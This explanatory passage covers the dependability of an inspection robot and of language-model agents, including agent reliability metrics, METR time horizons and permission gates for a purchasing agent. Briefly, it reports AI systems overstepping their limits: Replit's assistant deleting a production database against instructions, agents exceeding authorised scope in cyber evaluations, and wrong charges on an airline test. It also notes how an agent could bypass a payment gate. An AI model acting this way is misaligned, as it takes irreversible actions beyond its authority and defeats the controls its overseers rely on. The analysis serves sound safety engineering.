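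Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the further objection that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the effect of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a modern car. It matters less to a pedestrian, who has to cross in front of the cars and drivers actually on the road. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped, which limits the claim to that operational profile.

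Koopman, quoted by Infobae, argues that dashboards that report totals can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The power cut in San Francisco supports his argument, because a stationary car that delays an ambulance does not appear in any of these crash rates. But raw totals can also overstate the danger. Infobae counts 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal reports, which include any physical contact. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

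### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

Crash rates can be measured only after the cars are on the road. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving cannot establish safety before release. They recommend other methods, such as simulation, along with pilot studies and rules that change as evidence accumulates. Waymo also describes its crash record as "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness by a separate safety case.

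A safety case is a kind of assurance case, a written argument that a system is dependable enough for a stated use. It breaks one main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for direct evidence. The main claim for the inspection robot might be that, on the plant's present schedule and with the present software, it fails to stop for a person in fewer than two encounters per 1,000. The case could support this with four smaller claims:

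1. The program never decides to drive while it believes that a person is near. The evidence is a model-checking proof.
2. The recogniser misses fewer than one person in 1,000. The evidence is a test with 2,995 encounters and no misses.
3. The brakes fail to stop the robot within 1.5 metres in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. The evidence is a similar test on the plant's floors.
4. The tests contained the same mix of situations as real patrols. The evidence is a comparison with patrol records.

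The proof covers decisions that are too numerous to test exhaustively, and the tests measure what the proof assumes. The records link the tests to actual use. Field data can then show whether the main claim was too optimistic.

If the engineers have 95% confidence in each of the four smaller claims, they can be sure of only 80% confidence in all of them together, because the four 5% doubts could add up to 20%. To have 95% confidence in the whole, they would need 98.75% confidence in each claim, and the recogniser's test would grow from 2,995 encounters to 4,380.

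The argument can also fail when every piece of evidence is sound, and a reviewer who checked each claim against its evidence would find nothing wrong. Suppose the testers counted a person as recognised at any distance. The recogniser could pass the test by detecting people only when they are one metre away, although the robot needs 1.5 metres to stop. The second and third claims would both be true, and the robot would still hit somebody. The case also leaves out the two doors of the solvent room, because its main claim covers only stopping for people.

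Evidence can also become outdated. Pan and colleagues' version of such a document has headings for the intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, measures, tests and monitoring. Another heading covers its limits and the changes that require engineers to renew it. The robot's case would need renewal after a new schedule or a retrained recogniser, and somebody has to check whether either has happened.

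The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence that supports approval. A plant could ask a second team to look for ways the main claim might be false even though all the smaller claims are true. This team might well find the one-metre problem, but the solvent room would be harder to spot unless someone on the team had worked there.

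## Do the same attributes describe AI agents built on language models?

Suppose the plant also uses a software agent to order spare parts for the inspection robot. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is a program that connects the model to other software. The agent reads a technician's request, compares suppliers, asks the technician to confirm the order, and pays. Each of these actions is a tool call, a structured message that tells another program what to do.

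Most of the earlier vocabulary applies directly to this agent. Paying the wrong supplier is a failure, a misread part number in its memory is an error, and handing the order to a person is its safe stop. But the agent may handle a request correctly on Monday and get the same request wrong on Tuesday, with the same software and prices. This is normal for a language-model agent, although in a pump it would indicate an intermittent fault.

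### Twelve measures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reviews practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, and divides an agent's reliability into four dimensions. Consistency means behaving the same way on repeated runs. Robustness means coping with faults and changed conditions. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety means that its failures do limited harm. Twelve measures, each between 0 and 1, cover the four dimensions.

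| Dimension | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Same mix of actions | 1 minus the average divergence between two runs' action frequencies |
| | Same order of actions | 1 minus the average edit distance between two runs, as a share of the longer run |
| | Same use of resources | exp(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean |
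| Robustness (three measures) | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
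| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with violations |

The two measures of actions can differ sharply. Suppose the purchasing agent looks up a price, checks stock, asks for confirmation and then pays, but on the next run it pays before asking for confirmation. Both runs contain the same actions, so the mix of actions scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other requires replacing two of the four steps, so the order scores 0.5.

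The overall score is

R = (consistency + robustness + predictability)/3.

Predictability here is the Brier score alone. Robustness is the average of its three measures, and consistency is the average of outcome, action and resource consistency, where action consistency is itself the average of two measures. Safety has its own score, 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation), where a low, medium or high severity counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

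### Small gains over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They excluded the other 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because those contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

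Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used a language model to judge whether the agent had broken any rules. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, but small differences in how computers round and schedule calculations can still change the output.

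Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules.

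The way the overall score is built partly hides progress. Scores for broken tools and changed formats were already close to 1 for most models, so they had little room to rise. Outcome consistency is also as high for consistent failure as for consistent success. An agent with a 0.9 chance of success on each task scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and so does one with a 0.1 chance. Raising an agent's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore leave its outcome consistency unchanged, even though its chance of five successes in a row would rise from 0.00001 to 0.59.

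The formula can give different scores to two agents with equal accuracy. An agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks scores 1, while one that has a 90% chance of solving each task scores 0.64. The first is easier to manage, because its owner can learn which tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

With only five runs, these scores are also too high on average. The expected excess is 4p(1 − p)/5, and it would shrink with more runs. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, and one with p = 0.9 scores 0.71 instead of 0.64.

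### Reliable at failing

An agent that fails almost every task can still get a perfect total. Suppose that on every run it solves the same one of the 26 airline tasks and fails the other 25, always with the same steps and costs. Rewording the tasks or introducing faults doesn't change its results, and it has full confidence on the task it solves and none on the rest. Its consistency, robustness and predictability are all 1, although its accuracy is under 4%.

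Rabanser and colleagues intended the scores to be independent of capability, and point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. This view is reasonable if the airline gives the agent only the task it can do. But reliability in the classical sense is continuity of correct service, which an agent that fails 25 kinds of request every time does not provide.

The robustness score has a similar gap. If an agent solves 13 of 26 tasks with the original wording and only the other 13 with the new wording, its accuracy is the same in both tests. It therefore scores 1, even though rewording changed the result of every task.

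Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the total because averaging could hide rare disasters. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%, and they want any fall in safety treated as a breach of a hard limit. But their safety score is also an average. That agent would score 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks. An operator would need to see the number of severe violations separately.

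A small test also cannot rule out rare severe violations. If an agent completed all 130 airline runs without one, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate would be 2.3% per run. This limit assumes that the runs are independent, but five attempts at the same task are hardly independent. If each task counted only once, the limit would be 10.9%.

None of the scores refers to a period of time. Suppose the purchasing agent handles each order correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. At 20 orders a day, the probability of no failures is 0.82 over one day and 0.37 over five days. At a plant with two orders a day, the five-day probability would be 0.90. Pan and colleagues therefore ask for a stated period and a record of exposure. An agent's exposure could be measured in hours of tasks or number of tool calls.

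### What happens to the classical attributes

Pan and colleagues add two properties to the four dimensions. Recoverability is whether people can restore what a failure has damaged, and governability is whether they can keep the agent within its authority and stop it. The table matches all six with the classical attributes.

| Property of an agent | Closest classical idea | What the classical idea adds |
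|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Reliability | Results must be correct, over a stated period |
| Robustness | Reliability in stated operating conditions | How often each condition occurs |
| Predictability | Detection coverage | Detection must come in time for a safe response |
| Safety | Safety, with parts of integrity and confidentiality | A separate concern with catastrophic consequences |
| Recoverability | Maintainability | A probability of recovery within a given time |
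| Governability | Integrity, in part | Protection against improper changes to the system |
| None | Availability | Readiness at a given moment |

None of the measures covers availability. The tests count only tasks that the agent attempts, so an agent that is offline every afternoon could still score 1 on every measure. Fault robustness covers failing tools, but not an outage of the language model itself.

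For the predictability row, the researchers asked for the agent's confidence after it had finished, when the purchasing agent would already have paid. A low number could still prompt a refund, but the doubt would count towards detection coverage only if it arose before the payment.

Maintainability means something different for software agents, because restarting an agent is easy but reversing its actions may be impossible. Rabanser and colleagues mention that the AI assistant of Replit, a programming platform, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant itself could have been working again within seconds, so its repair time would not measure how long its users were without their data.

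In the newer list, Pan and colleagues count an agent's reasoning as part of its required function, so a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning is still a failure. Avižienis and colleagues would call the bad reasoning an error rather than a failure, since the service was correct. The stricter view makes sense if the purchasing agent chose the right pump by inventing a catalogue entry, because inventing entries will probably lead to a wrong order later. Pan and colleagues also count noticing incomplete reasoning and asking a person as reliable behaviour.

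Consistency also needs a different kind of formula. The requirement that equal requests always lead to equal outcomes is a hyperproperty, like the inspection robot's confidentiality policies, so a monitor that reads one run at a time cannot check it.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

A separate line of research relates an agent's success to the length of its tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete each task in a suite of mostly programming work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the resulting measure exactly. Let p(t) be the agent's probability of success on tasks that take people time t, and suppose it falls as t grows. The q-time horizon is the task length t at which p(t) = q. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person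 two hours, though the agent may finish them much sooner.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible curve, a constant failure rate λ per unit of human task time. Success then follows the same exponential formula as the robot's reliability, p(t) = exp(−λt), and doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. One possible mechanism is that a long task consists of many steps and a mistake at any step ruins the whole. The q-time horizon is −ln q/λ, so

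(80% horizon)/(50% horizon) = ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322.

The formula's predictions can be tested against METR's estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The formula fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 289 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27.

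A single model is weak evidence, and METR (2026) describes its margins of error as about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for Opus 4.5. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found the gap in other models too. Their 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than their 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.2 instead of 0.322.

The estimates at 80% are not direct measurements either. METR fits a logistic curve to the results for all task lengths,

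ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

and reads both horizons off it. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope β on the original suite is about 0.6. Moving from 50% to 80% raises the left-hand side by ln 4 = 1.39, so the task has to be shorter by 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 halvings, or a factor of about five. The test therefore compares two fitted curves, and the points near 80% have only part of the influence on METR's.

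In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant failure rate and accepted a new analysis that used a Weibull curve, p(t) = exp(−(t/b)ᵏ), where b sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k < 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people was 0.37. With k = 0.6, the ratio of the two horizons becomes 0.322^(1/0.6) = 0.15, which predicts 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, closer to 27 but still too long.

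### Hard tasks and easy tasks

The failure rate may fall because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The easier tasks make up a growing share of those the agent can still complete, so the rate can fall even if the agent gets no better at avoiding errors as it works. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Suppose that 18% of tasks are hard, with six failures per hour of human task time, and the rest are easy, with 0.1 failures per hour. Each task has a constant failure rate. At 27 minutes, the average success probability is

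0.18 × exp(−2.7) + 0.82 × exp(−0.045) = 0.80.

At 289 minutes it is 0.51, and almost all of that comes from the easy tasks. This mixture closely matches both of METR's figures for Opus 4.5. The agreement proves little, because the three numbers were chosen to produce it, but it shows that the horizons alone cannot rule out a constant rate within each task.

There is independent evidence that difficulty varies a great deal among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, which has a horizon of 137 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. Over six runs per task, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it failed at a constant rate as it worked, so that success depended only on task length, all six runs would have the same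 outcome on at most 7% of these tasks, rather than about two thirds.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Repeated runs of one system on one task all agreed in 83% of cases, while a model based on task length alone predicted about 60%. They also found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a ten-minute horizon would succeed on 87% of two-minute tasks and only 13% of 30-minute ones. So the time a task takes people cannot fully explain how hard it is for AI, even on average. The 80% horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 also lies near the end of this flat stretch of the success curve, where a slight change in the curve's height could move the estimate by many minutes.

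METR's success rates cannot distinguish between the two remaining explanations because each task has only one length. An engineer would also need to know when the agent made the mistake that caused the run to fail. If these mistakes were spread evenly over a task's steps, a constant failure rate would still fit that task, but if they were concentrated at the start, the agent's approach would matter more than how long it can work without a mistake.

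The 80% horizon is also ambiguous because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates the agent's chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from its chance on a random task of that length. For what a METR researcher took to be Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave a horizon of around 110 minutes by the first definition and about five by the second, while METR's own method by then gave 42. The second definition is the relevant one for a user who sends the agent whatever work comes in. But the five-minute figure may be too low, because many of the human completion times are rough estimates and the reanalysis treats errors in them as differences in difficulty.

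ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the error affected all tasks equally, both horizons would move by the same factor and their ratio would not change. Random errors would flatten the curve and lower the ratio, as mixed difficulty does.

The most recent data come from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When the models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. If open-ended work is harder than programming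 work of the same length, a suite that mixes the two will vary even more in difficulty.

The upper end of the curve matters most for dependability and is the least certain. For a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a constant failure rate puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 puts it at 15 seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

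### No payment before confirmation

An operator may not need to predict how often the purchasing agent makes mistakes if a separate program can block the worst ones. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like an untrusted account's. Independent gates, which the agent cannot waive, then enforce the restrictions. A gate is a monitor that can reject a tool call, so temporal logic can describe what it should allow.

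A first version of the payment rule is

□¬pay ∨ (¬pay U confirmed).

The first half covers runs in which no confirmation ever arrives. But this formula allows any number of payments after a single confirmation. A better rule links each payment to its own order o and amount a:

□(pay(o, a) → Y((¬pay(o) ∧ ¬cancel(o)) S confirm(o, a))).

Here Y means "at the previous step" and S means "since". A payment is allowed only if the technician has confirmed that order at that amount and nobody has paid for it or cancelled it since. The gate needs to store only the state of each order and does not need a model of the language model. The rule holds however the agent is prompted, as long as every payment passes through the gate.

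The rule can conflict with robustness. Suppose a payment call times out and the agent tries again, as a robust agent should when a tool fails. The gate blocks the second call because it has already recorded a payment. This prevents a double payment if the first call went through, but leaves the supplier unpaid if it didn't. The gate therefore has to check with the bank whether the first payment went through before it updates the order's state.

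Pan and colleagues cite work on two related designs, state machines that control an agent's steps and Transactional No-Regression, and report that researchers have evaluated such controls on agents handling untrusted data. A state machine could give the purchasing agent access to the payment tool only when an order was in the state "confirmed". Transactional No-Regression, as its name suggests, treats a group of changes as a transaction and rejects a result that leaves the system worse off. It suits database changes better than payments, which the plant may be unable to reverse.

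An ordering rule could prevent only some of the violations found in the τ-bench results. Rabanser and colleagues checked four constraints: no unauthorised changes, correct amounts, identity checks, and resistance to customers who try to get around the airline's policy. "No change to a booking before an identity check" has the same form as the payment rule. But wrong charges and refunds, the most common violation in all the models, can occur even when every step is in the right order. To catch them, the gate would have to calculate the correct amount itself, which requires a formal version of the airline's fare rules.

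The fact "confirmed" also needs a trustworthy source. If the technician writes "looks fine, but is there a cheaper one?", a language model might record this as consent, and the gate would then allow the payment. A button that shows the supplier and the amount would be safer, because the technician's click sets the fact directly.

Some failures involve no tool call. Pan and colleagues cite Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. A gate on the booking system would not have prevented this. Other failures bypass the gate. In some 2026 cyber evaluations, agents exceeded their authorised scope and affected real systems. A payment rule is of little use if the agent can also open a browser and log in to the bank, so that access has to be removed from the plant too.

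The problem grows when one agent gives work to another. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more authorisation violations in some hierarchies, even where the agents completed more of their tasks. They also report that agents built on the same model often fail together, so a second agent that approves payments may accept the first one's mistakes. If the purchasing agent sends a payment agent a summary saying the technician approved the order, the gate should check the technician's original confirmation, because the summary may be wrong.
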